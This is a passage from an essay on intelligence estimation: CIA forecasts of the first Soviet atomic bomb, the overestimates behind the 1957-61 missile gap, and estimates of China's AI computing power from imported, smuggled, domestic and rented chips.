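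The calcium and ore estimates still conflicted two years later. By mid-1949 the plant had distilled enough calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium, while the ore estimate put the probable amount at 850 tons and the possible amount at 1,320. The analysts settled on an estimate of one reactor, although the calcium suggested two.

The nuclear analysts studied the Bitterfeld reports closely and then discounted them, so it is not quite right that the CIA failed to consider them, as Burr (2009) writes in an introduction to declassified documents on the test. Discounting them was not absurd, because a government can order more of a material than it can use at once, and Lowenhaupt still thought in the 1970s that some of the calcium had gone to build up stocks of uranium. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, well below what the calcium had suggested. But others soon followed,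 and by the mid-1950s their total power was perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts. Believing the calcium figures would therefore have improved the analysts' forecast of the Soviet stockpile, but not necessarily their forecast of the first test.

American and British officials trusted the calcium evidence enough to plan sabotage based on it. In 1948 they prepared to have the British agent add a special form of boron to the calcium, which would have ruined the uranium made from it. Distillation at Bitterfeld then stopped for a year, and the agent grew afraid of being caught. After the Soviet test, the boron was quietly returned to the United States.

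### The American timetable

The analysts used the pace of the Manhattan Project to estimate the date of the first Soviet bomb. The first American reactor ran on 2 December 1942, and the first American bomb exploded thirty-one and a half months later, on 16 July 1945. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had reached the reactor stage and would, at worst, continue at the American rate. Thirty-one and a half months from 1 June 1947 is the middle of January 1950, and the analysts gave that month as the absolute lower limit.

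The Soviet programme took almost exactly as long as the American one to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test, although Steury concludes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the programme. Lowenhaupt later learned that the first Soviet research reactor had begun to work in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946, 32 months before the test. An analyst who had known that date and added the American interval would have predicted a bomb in August 1949.

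The Bitterfeld plant had supplied a clue to this date. In November 1946 the Russians sent it limits on impurities based on theory alone. In February 1947 they replaced these with much more realistic limits, evidently because they had now measured how real uranium behaved. The analysts noticed the change but thought the measurements came from a partial model of a reactor, about a tenth of full size. This was a reasonable guess, but it helped make their timeline six months late.

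This accounts for most of the error in the earliest date, but the most probable date was three years later. Lowenhaupt's account suggests why. The engineers in his section were used to calculating the minimum time for a job and then estimating the delay. The analysts' beliefs about poor ore, export controls and Soviet industry could affect that second estimate, but there was hardly any delay.

### Spies, German scientists and heavy water

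The Soviet programme also had help that the Manhattan Project had lacked. Its scientists knew from the start that a bomb would work. They could read the Smyth Report, an official American account published in August 1945, and they had spies. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. He had worked there on implosion, the technique used to set off a plutonium bomb. Fuchs confessed in February 1950, and the authorities arrested his courier, Harry Gold, in May.

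Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. By that estimate, the test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951, soon after the CIA's earliest date but two or three years before its most probable one. Stolen designs let Soviet scientists skip some experiments, as distillation may let an AI laboratory do, but the scientists still had to refine the uranium and build the reactors.

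Before the test, the analysts thought that the shortage of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviet Union gained from spies and German scientists. Steury found that in July 1950, five months after Fuchs had confessed, they still saw no benefit to the Soviet Union from its spying on the Manhattan Project. Soviet agents had also infiltrated the British and American circles that were tracking the Soviet program. Lowenhaupt names Donald Maclean, who served as secretary to the British-American committee on atomic policy, and Kim Philby, the British secret service's representative at the CIA.

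The analysts did much better at finding the German scientists. Lowenhaupt's earlier article, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, describes how they checked intercepted letters for postmarks, weather and train times, and questioned Germans who had been to the Soviet Union for job interviews and then fled west. One of these Germans, Adolf Krebs, reported that Riehl was producing uranium metal on an industrial scale. But the letters showed very little beyond where the scientists lived, and so gave little indication of how far their work had progressed. Several of the German groups worked on separating uranium isotopes, but their methods played no part in the first Soviet bomb because it used plutonium.

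Heavy water also misled the analysts. A plutonium reactor that runs on natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. By July 1949 the United States had what the State Department note called definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, but it had heard no rumours of suitable graphite. The analysts applied the scarce-input method again, to heavy water, and worked out that a programme relying on heavy water alone could not produce a bomb before mid-1951. They did not rule out graphite, and kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they had seen signs of a plant for extracting plutonium. According to the Wilson Center's article, Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific head, had told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

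The purity of the calcium might have shown which type of reactor the Soviets were building. A heavy-water reactor tolerates many more impurities than a graphite one, so the strict Soviet limits pointed to graphite. Lowenhaupt supposes that his colleagues missed this because the United States, having learned to make very pure uranium, used it in both types of reactor, and they assumed that the Russians would do the same, which is an example of mirror-imaging.

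### How the United States detected the test

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged the United States to monitor the upper atmosphere continuously for radioactivity. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* reports that intelligence officials looked into the idea and found that nobody yet had a way to detect a distant explosion. In September General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, nevertheless ordered the air force to build a detection system.

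The new office spent much of its time fighting for money. It asked for $30 million for its first year of research and development, and had to settle first for $12 million and then $6 million. Weather aircraft carrying filter papers were flying regular routes by the spring of 1949. They had raised 111 alerts, all of which had natural causes.

On 3 September 1949 an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. The paper gave 85 counts of radioactivity a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. The threshold had been 100 until shortly before, so this reading would not have caused an alert under the old rule. A second filter paper from the same flight gave 153. Northrup, the office's technical director, and Rock recall that a classified chart from Friday's intelligence briefing was still in the room. The chart gave 1951 as the earliest possible date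 for a Soviet test.

The air force sent out 92 special flights in two weeks and collected more than 500 samples. Different products of nuclear fission decay at different speeds, so their proportions show roughly when the fission took place, and tracing the winds backwards shows where. The samples pointed to an explosion in Asia in the last days of August. An early *Report of Surveillance* also listed a volcano, an accident at a Russian plant, and gases from the Americans' own plutonium works as possible causes. The Defense Secretary, Louis Johnson, preferred to believe that a Soviet reactor had blown up. A panel under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, confirmed that it was a bomb.

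The system nearly lost its funding in the same fortnight. A review panel appointed in the spring had recommended ending its research phase, and by 16 September the Pentagon's research board had ordered a stop to further spending. The chairman reversed the order only after the air force told him what it had just found. The panel's recommendation was largely understandable, since the agreed estimate put a Soviet bomb several years away. The system succeeded because Strauss and the air force had prepared for a test well before the analysts expected one.

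On 23 September Truman announced the explosion, saying in a statement published by the Truman Library that such a development "was to be expected". On 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, CIA analysts who had not heard about the samples had published a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

In October Hillenkoetter told the congressional committee on atomic energy, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," arguing that the estimate had been only a few months out. The chairman, Brien McMahon, then read aloud the passage giving mid-1953, and Senator Eugene Milliken called the estimate a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter was measuring from the earliest date and the senators from the most probable one. His defence was weaker than it sounds, because the earliest date was supposed to be a limit and the Soviet test came before it. A planner has more reason to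 complain when an event falls outside the whole range than when an analyst's best guess proves wrong.

The government acted as if the test had surprised it. Burr counts the test among the causes of NSC 68, the April 1950 policy paper that called for a massive increase in military spending.

### Why the estimates were wrong

Soviet secrecy is the simplest explanation for the wrong estimates, but it explains only part of the error well. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game* (Bukharin, 2004) describes a long Soviet campaign of denial and deception, with nuclear plants in ten closed cities. Secrecy explains why nobody in the West knew about the reactor of December 1946, and so most of the ten-month error in the earliest date. It doesn't explain the other three years nearly as well, because analysts knew about the calcium and understood what it was for. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spymaster,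 later suggested that Soviet deception had misled the Americans about uranium. Steury rejects this and finds that the Americans drew the wrong conclusions from genuine surveys.

Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed overconfidence in those surveys. A month after the test he complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He was referring to estimates of Soviet ore that relied entirely on geological reasoning from old data. Steury adds that scientists may have been more comfortable with geology than with reports from secret sources. The documents support Machle's explanation best, since the analysts explicitly preferred the ore figure in their June 1947 report. British intelligence also relied mainly on the shortage of uranium, and in July 1948 it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

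Others blamed the way intelligence was organised. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The office spent its time on Berlin, the Italian elections and Soviet intentions. The nuclear analysts sent out regular status reports, but before the test a committee investigating the CIA had criticised poor coordination in scientific intelligence. Houghton contrasts this with the war, when a single organisation under Groves correctly found that Germany was far from a bomb. The comparison is a little unfair, because in Germany American teams could follow the army and question the scientists. Much of Groves's section also moved into the new agency as a unit, so some of the people who had been right about Germany were wrong about the Soviet Union. Every agency consulted in July 1948 had agreed with the estimate.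 Better coordination might have brought the Bitterfeld evidence to more readers, but there is little sign that they would have believed it.

Houghton's main explanation is that Americans had a low opinion of Soviet science and industry. In May 1945 a DuPont manager told Groves that Soviet mechanics had let the machinery of an ammonia plant pound itself to pieces. Groves later told Congress that a Soviet bomb would take 15 to 20 years, and Bush argued that a dictatorship was badly suited to new science. A joke of the time held that the Russians could not smuggle a bomb into America in a suitcase because they had not yet learned to make the suitcase. American physicists who had worked with Soviet colleagues before the war knew better, but many also wanted international control of atomic energy, and officials had stopped listening to them.

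Evidence of Soviet ability was available in libraries. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a later study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the air force. Using papers from 1939 and 1940, the study found that Soviet nuclear physics had been as advanced as any other country's. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up a uranium committee in April 1940. CIA analysts were less dismissive than Groves, since they always allowed that the Soviets might have a bomb in the early 1950s. Contempt for Soviet industry probably affected officials' sense that they had time more than it affected the CIA's estimates. It may still have added to the three years of slippage, though no surviving estimate gives it as a reason.

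Americans still had a low opinion of Soviet scientists after the test. At the October hearing and for years afterwards, they attributed the bomb to the Smyth Report, an early start, espionage, uranium from abroad, disregard for safety and captured Germans. Some of these had helped, but Houghton notes that the ability of Soviet scientists was not among the explanations.

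## Projecting a build-up nobody has seen: the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet atomic bomb came sooner than the CIA expected, but within ten years American analysts were overestimating how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have. These missiles could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and nothing could stop them after launch. In 1957 the analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ready by mid-1961, and in 1960 they thought it would probably have 140 to 200, but it had only four launchers. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* defines the "missile gap" as a comparison between the number of ICBMs the United States had scheduled and the larger number analysts expected the Soviet Union to have.

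This time the analysts knew the weapon itself quite well. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957, and two days later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Much of the analysts' other information came from radar and from radio signals intercepted from missiles in flight. In February 1961 Sherman Kent dictated a briefing note that survives in a CIA file, *History of the "Missile Gap"* (CIA, 1970). He was confident that the United States had detected virtually all the successful launches, and that it could judge the missile's range closely and its accuracy within tolerable limits.

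Kent thought that production and deployment were "very different ground". The evidence was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give no numbers. But the ICBM was the one Soviet weapon that the United States could not counter, and American defence planners needed figures, so he felt he had no choice. The analysts therefore projected the size of the Soviet force from what the Soviet Union could build and what they thought it would want.

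### From "could have" to "will probably have"

In December 1957, two months after the first Sputnik, the agencies agreed on a special estimate, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957). They knew of only four launches from Tyuratam, two of which had put satellites into orbit. They judged that the Soviet Union would probably have up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it "could probably" have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10.

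Adding two years to the first date gives a range of mid-1960 to mid-1961, the same dates as in a November 1968 talking paper by Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had worked on the estimates. Adding three years would extend the range to mid-1962, the limit given in an earlier CIA briefing note, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

"Could" refers to capacity. The Soviet Union may have been able to build 500 missiles if it had given up enough else, so the small force it did build does not refute the figure. But the same estimate said that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial force as rapidly as possible, and the analysts had defined "substantial" as 500, so a reader would naturally take 500 as a forecast. Stoertz himself called it the greatest overestimate of the period. The prediction of the first 10 missiles was wrong on any reading. According to the Arms Control Association's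 *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first Soviet ICBM went on combat duty in January 1960, and there were only two by the end of that year.

The analysts admitted that 500 was an arbitrary definition. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the number to an earlier scare about bombers. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at an air display over Moscow. Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed. They estimated the factory's output from its floor space, added a second labour shift and a second factory, and projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to attack the United States, so the two calculations seemed to confirm each other.

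CIA economists then studied the numbers painted on the bombers' tails and found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. By 1960 the Soviet Union had only about 120 heavy bombers in service. In Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence had by then replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. That would explain the arbitrary figure of 500, though the figure does not prove his account.

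Analysts first estimated a probable Soviet force in February 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (CIA, 1960). They expected 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and reached this range in two steps.

The analysts first estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to be highly confident of crippling the bases of the Strategic Air Command (the American nuclear bomber force), along with unprotected missile sites and command posts. It would need 225 missiles on launchers if its ICBM had the best performance consistent with the evidence, and 470 if it had the worst. Destroying the protected sites as well would take between 480 and 1,340. The analysts thought that only a crash programme could provide 480 by mid-1961, and they saw no sign of one.

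The analysts then asked what a vigorous but orderly programme would produce. They assumed that one large factory was already building up to 15 missiles a month and that construction crews were building up to nine launchers a month. This gave 140 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, or 200 with a second factory. The whole range thus depended on the output of one or two assumed factories. The analysts made no allowance for serious breakdowns, although they recognised that such programmes usually have them.

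The first step involved some mirror-imaging. The analysts supposed that Soviet planners would calculate how many missiles it would take to destroy the American bases and see 1961 as their best chance, because the United States would have more protected missiles after that. They acknowledged that their results were very sensitive to any difference between their assumptions and Soviet ones, but they had no direct evidence of what the Soviet assumptions were.

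The change from "could" to "probably" caused a political row. In January 1960 the Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier figures had dealt with theoretical Soviet capability, while the new ones showed what the Soviet Union probably would do. A year earlier, his predecessor had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson asked why the basis of the estimates had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, replied that there was new evidence as well as a new basis. The test record supported him. A panel of American missile experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but it had carried out only 25, and the panel concluded that the programme was deliberate and not a crash effort. Still, part of the fall from 500 to 200 came from estimating what the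 Soviet Union probably would do instead of what it could do.

The main estimates and the services' dissents for mid-1961 developed as follows.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate of ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 possible | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 probable | 185 | About 140 |
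| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 | No separate figure |
| Later count | 4 | | |

### Khrushchev's boasts

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. He also bragged that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". That June, CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

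The intelligence agencies had some reason to believe Khrushchev's claim. In 1957 they had observed that Soviet announcements of this kind usually had a real achievement behind them, and the announcement of the first ICBM test had been true. In 1960 they re-examined all the evidence while preparing *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an estimate that the State Department later published. They could not establish how many missiles any factory was making, or identify any operational launch site away from the test range. They still believed that mass production was under way. The tests had been going on since 1957, most had succeeded, and the pace had quickened since early 1959, which seemed to make Khrushchev's claim more credible. But a country that was still perfecting its missile, or planned to replace it with a better one, could have carried out the same tests.

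Khrushchev had a real missile and needed only to exaggerate how many. Soviet secrecy, which had hidden the country's progress before 1949, now helped him by hiding its lack of progress. When his son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles was not so important as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. This kind of deception takes little effort, and it is hard for analysts to dismiss when they have just watched a successful test. It also hurt the Soviet Union. Bird and Bird record that the apparent success of the Soviet missile and space programmes led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

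### High and low dissents

In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a single projection. They set out three in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, another estimate that the State Department has published, and attached 36 dissenting footnotes. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA, 1961) gives the figures for mid-1961: 150 ICBMs according to the CIA, 200 according to the Air Force and 50 according to the Army and Navy. For mid-1963 the three projections were 400, 700 and 200. (Kaplan places the Army and Navy's figure of 50 in the February estimate, but an advance text of its conclusions has them at about 140.)

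The obvious explanation is money. A high estimate of the Soviet missile force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funds and gained from a low estimate. Kaplan writes that Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Lanphier was then working for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, and Symington hoped to run for president.

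The services' interests match the order of their estimates, but they do not explain why every estimate was too high. Neither the State Department nor the CIA had missiles or bombers to buy. Yet in February 1960 State's analysts thought the true number would be near the top of the range, and in June 1961 they still expected 75 to 125. The CIA's estimate of 150 was closer to the Air Force's 200 than to the Army and Navy's 50, and even 50 was more than ten times the real number. Every agency assumed from the start that the Soviet Union was steadily deploying its first ICBM, and they argued about how fast it was doing so.

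The Air Force officers probably believed what they wrote. In their dissent of February 1960, they argued that Soviet leaders would not settle for deterring an American attack and wanted "decisive military superiority". They concluded that the Soviet Union was aiming for 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963 and 880 a year later. Someone who held that view of Soviet aims would expect a large force whether or not his service gained from the estimate.

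The lowest estimates were also not necessarily the most careful, since analysts who always expect little of a rival will sometimes come closest to the truth. According to Kaplan, the CIA and Air Force distrusted Navy intelligence because its head had refused for many years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

### Comparing Soviet estimates with American plans

The agencies did not publish their estimates, which did not compare Soviet forces with American ones. Politicians and journalists made the comparison from leaks and testimony. They often used the number of ICBMs that the Soviet Union might build and the number that the United States had scheduled, which according to Kaplan was 24 Atlas missiles in 1960 and 65 in 1961. The Soviet figure was what the country might build if it tried its hardest and everything went well, while the American figure was a budgeted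 plan that Washington could enlarge. Stoertz judged that the estimates contributed to the missile-gap crisis but did not cause it.

Secrecy made the comparison harder to correct. Nobody in Congress knew about the U-2 flights. President Eisenhower had asked an aide what had happened to the bomber gap and learned that the prediction had rested on false assumptions about bomber production. He therefore doubted the new scare, but he could not tell his critics why without revealing his sources. Symington and most other Democrats had heard mainly the Air Force's figures, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

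RAND's analysts were not much better informed. From 1959 they received estimates only from the Air Force, and did not know that other agencies had lower ones. They checked whether their conclusions would hold for a smaller Soviet force of 250 or even 150 missiles, and found American bombers still in danger. They did not think to test 50, the Army and Navy's figure. The United States had put its first Atlas into service in September 1959, and according to the Arms Control Association it never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union in these years.

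### What changed in 1961

Eisenhower halted U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In May 1960, after the flights had resumed, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, and the flights over its territory ended for good. Powers had been on his way to photograph several suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the Soviet Union was building launchers.

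Satellites replaced the U-2 flights. In August 1960 the first fully successful flight of CORONA, a secret American satellite programme, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground. A flight in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. By the following summer analysts had identified two complexes under construction and ruled out many suspected sites.

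Other evidence indicated that the Soviet Union had largely passed over its first ICBM. In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed or injured hundreds of people. Moscow reported only that the commander of its missile forces had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed unusually many flights into the test range and gradually worked out what had happened. By April 1961 they had detected tests of two new ICBMs. The original ICBM was reliable but huge. Its fuel had to be kept extremely cold, so crews could not leave it in the missile for long, and each launcher needed a great deal of equipment. One of the new missiles was smaller and used fuel that could be stored.

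That same spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who had offered his services to the West, met British and American officers and told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev had practically no ICBMs but wanted to give the impression of a great force, and warned that there would be many missiles eventually. His report made a very small force seem more plausible, though the CIA did not revise its figures on his word alone.

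The June 1961 estimate still gave 50 to 100 launchers. Within months the analysts thought this was probably too high. They explained in a memorandum, since published by the State Department, that the figure had assumed a relatively steady deployment of the first ICBM. On 21 September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and to press on with the next type.

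Later analysis lowered the number for mid-1961 to four, so even the smallest projection in the February 1960 range had been 35 times that number. The September analysts also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The February 1960 estimate for that date had been 350 to 450. Once analysts could see the missile sites and knew roughly how long it took to build one, they could forecast two years ahead quite well.

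### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Before the satellites, the analysts reasoned that missiles might have been deployed even though they had no firm evidence of it. Whether this was sound reasoning depends on how likely they were to find any missiles that had been deployed.

Suppose that before searching, analysts put the probability of a large deployment at p, and that the search has a chance d of detecting it if it exists. They can find nothing in two ways. There may be a deployment that they miss, which has probability p(1 − d), or there may be none, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd, so the probability of a deployment after a search that finds nothing is

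p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If analysts are 80 per cent sure that the missiles are there, and their search had only a one-in-ten chance of detecting them, finding nothing lowers the probability to 78 per cent. The analysts are right to carry on almost as before. If the search had a nine-in-ten chance, the probability falls to 29 per cent. Giving little weight to a search that finds nothing is therefore sound when collection is poor, but it becomes a serious mistake as collection improves.

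In 1959 the analysts had good reason to think that d was low. The U-2 had not covered many of the places where missiles might be. They also thought the ICBM might travel by rail and fire from little more than a concrete slab beside a spur track, which would be hard to recognise in a photograph. By the autumn of 1961 they judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they knew the launch sites in the field looked much like those on the test ranges.

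But d also depends on how many sites there are to find. If photographs cover a tenth of the likely area and analysts recognise any site they see, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding a lone site. With ten sites scattered independently, the chance of finding at least one is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With half the area covered, the chance of missing all ten is less than one in a thousand. Finding nothing may therefore be strong evidence against a large force but still leave a small one possible. The June 1961 estimate allowed for this to some extent, saying that the lack of evidence could be due to limited coverage and Soviet secrecy, or to deployment on a small scale.

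A build-up could also be detected without photographs. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, estimated from American experience that the projected 500 missiles would require numerous factories and up to half a million construction workers. In an essay included in Bird and Bird, the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter argue that gaps in the U-2's coverage could explain the failure to find launch sites but not the absence of all these other signs. If they are right, the rule was already doubtful in 1960 for a force of hundreds, though it still held for a few dozen.

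The value of d was high for flight tests all along, because American radar in Turkey covered both Soviet test ranges. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM tests. Lanphier pointed out that in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so six tests could not lead to 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. The official figures did contradict each other, but he concluded that the CIA was missing tests. An investigation found no extra ones. Over the next several months Dulles and his staff reluctantly accepted that the estimate of the missile force must be wrong, as the formula would suggest when d is high and a search finds nothing.

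Re-examining old evidence raises d much less than looking somewhere new. In the spring of 1960 an interagency group evaluated about 95 suspected launch locations, many of them from an Air Force list. It could confirm only Tyuratam, and rated four others possible. Dulles also put about 30 analysts on a special missile task force. After six months its chief reported no major breakthrough and expected none, because U-2 photographs were no longer coming in.

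Someone can keep believing in hidden missiles in two ways, however good the search becomes. One is to keep lowering d by imagining better hiding places. Kaplan describes intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command who argued that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If the missiles could be in any old building, a photograph of an empty field is no evidence against them. The other is to start with a very high p. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of a deployment will still be 91 per cent sure after a failed search that had a nine-in-ten chance of finding it. In September 1961, when the other agencies had agreed on 10 to 25 launchers, the Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961.

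### British estimates from the same evidence

British intelligence had very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence on Soviet missiles to the Americans, but estimated the ICBM force more accurately. Most of the difference must have come from what the analysts in each country assumed. For most of the period, however, the British did poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened Europe, so their assumptions evidently did not work for every class of missile. An agency's good record on one question is therefore a weak reason to trust it on the next. Analysts in both countries were also slow to abandon positions they had taken.

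American analysts estimated the shorter-range missiles more accurately than the ICBMs. New evidence in 1961 supported their estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, though they had expected mobile units and found mostly fixed sites. The Soviet Union had built a large missile force within a few years, as the analysts had said it could, but they had misjudged which missiles its leaders would choose to build first. Most of the force could reach only Europe and other nearby regions, and in September 1961 the analysts conceded that Soviet planners apparently wanted more of these shorter-range missiles than they had supposed.

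After the gap had closed, analysts made the opposite mistake about Soviet leaders' choices. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a chapter in a history of these estimates, analysts in the 1960s underestimated what those leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

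## Counting a rival's chips and looking for hidden data centres

Analysts who estimate China's AI capacity usually begin with advanced chips, much as analysts in the 1940s began with uranium. Every large model needs thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch firm makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Because the trade runs through so few companies, much of it leaves records in company accounts, customs data and court papers.

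Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the short and imprecise numbers that AI can often work with. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit leaves out memory, which matters a good deal. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export limits, counts as only 0.15 of an H100. But it moves data in and out of memory so fast that it is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' questions.

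### Bought, smuggled, made and rented

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria counted China's total computing power as of about the end of 2025 by adding up four sources.

| Source of computing power | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
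| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total was about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

Zakaria was most confident in the figure for legal imports, because the sellers are listed companies that report their sales. Nearly half of that figure comes from about 1.5 million H20 chips, which China could buy until April 2025.

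Legal imports for 2026 are much harder to estimate, because Washington has since allowed sales of the H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that the American rule would permit 900,000 of them. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, may produce in the year. But China has its own restrictions on imports. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, a market analysis published in August 2026, found that H200 shipments were still highly uncertain, and expected domestic chips to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end market. In December 2025 TrendForce had expected them to take about half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion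 in AI chip revenue this year*.

Estimates of chip smuggling start from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 offers of banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, later estimated the trade in two ways. It first counted the chips alleged to have left the legal supply chain, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this total. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seemed to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.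 Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Epoch AI then guessed what share of smuggling is detected. It chose 25 per cent as the middle value, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers inside China by their likely sales and added an allowance for chips that bypass the market, to get 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

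The three smuggling estimates are not fully independent, so their overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers and sales. All three also depend heavily on a few large cases. When the Supermicro case became public, Zakaria's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap suggests more than $3 billion of smuggling, but it covers only that route.

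Computing power rented abroad is the largest and least certain item in the count. American rules generally allowed such rentals when Zakaria made his count, some months before the November 2026 limits. He added up clusters that Chinese companies use in South-East Asia and elsewhere, including a very large one linked to ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then allowed for others he had not found. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell him how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide are available to rent, so supply hardly limits how much China could be renting.

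The time signals take to travel does not seem to prevent Chinese laboratories from using these distant chips for large training runs. The chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers can send their instructions from anywhere. Zakaria doubted that such runs were possible because of the delay, but a reader of his article objected that Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

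An analyst then has to subtract the chips that are broken, idle or busy serving customers. Large AI data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. If 70 per cent of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are working and half of those serve customers, about a million remain for research and training. The half is an assumption, because companies rarely disclose the split. Many companies share that million, so no single laboratory can use all of it to train one model.

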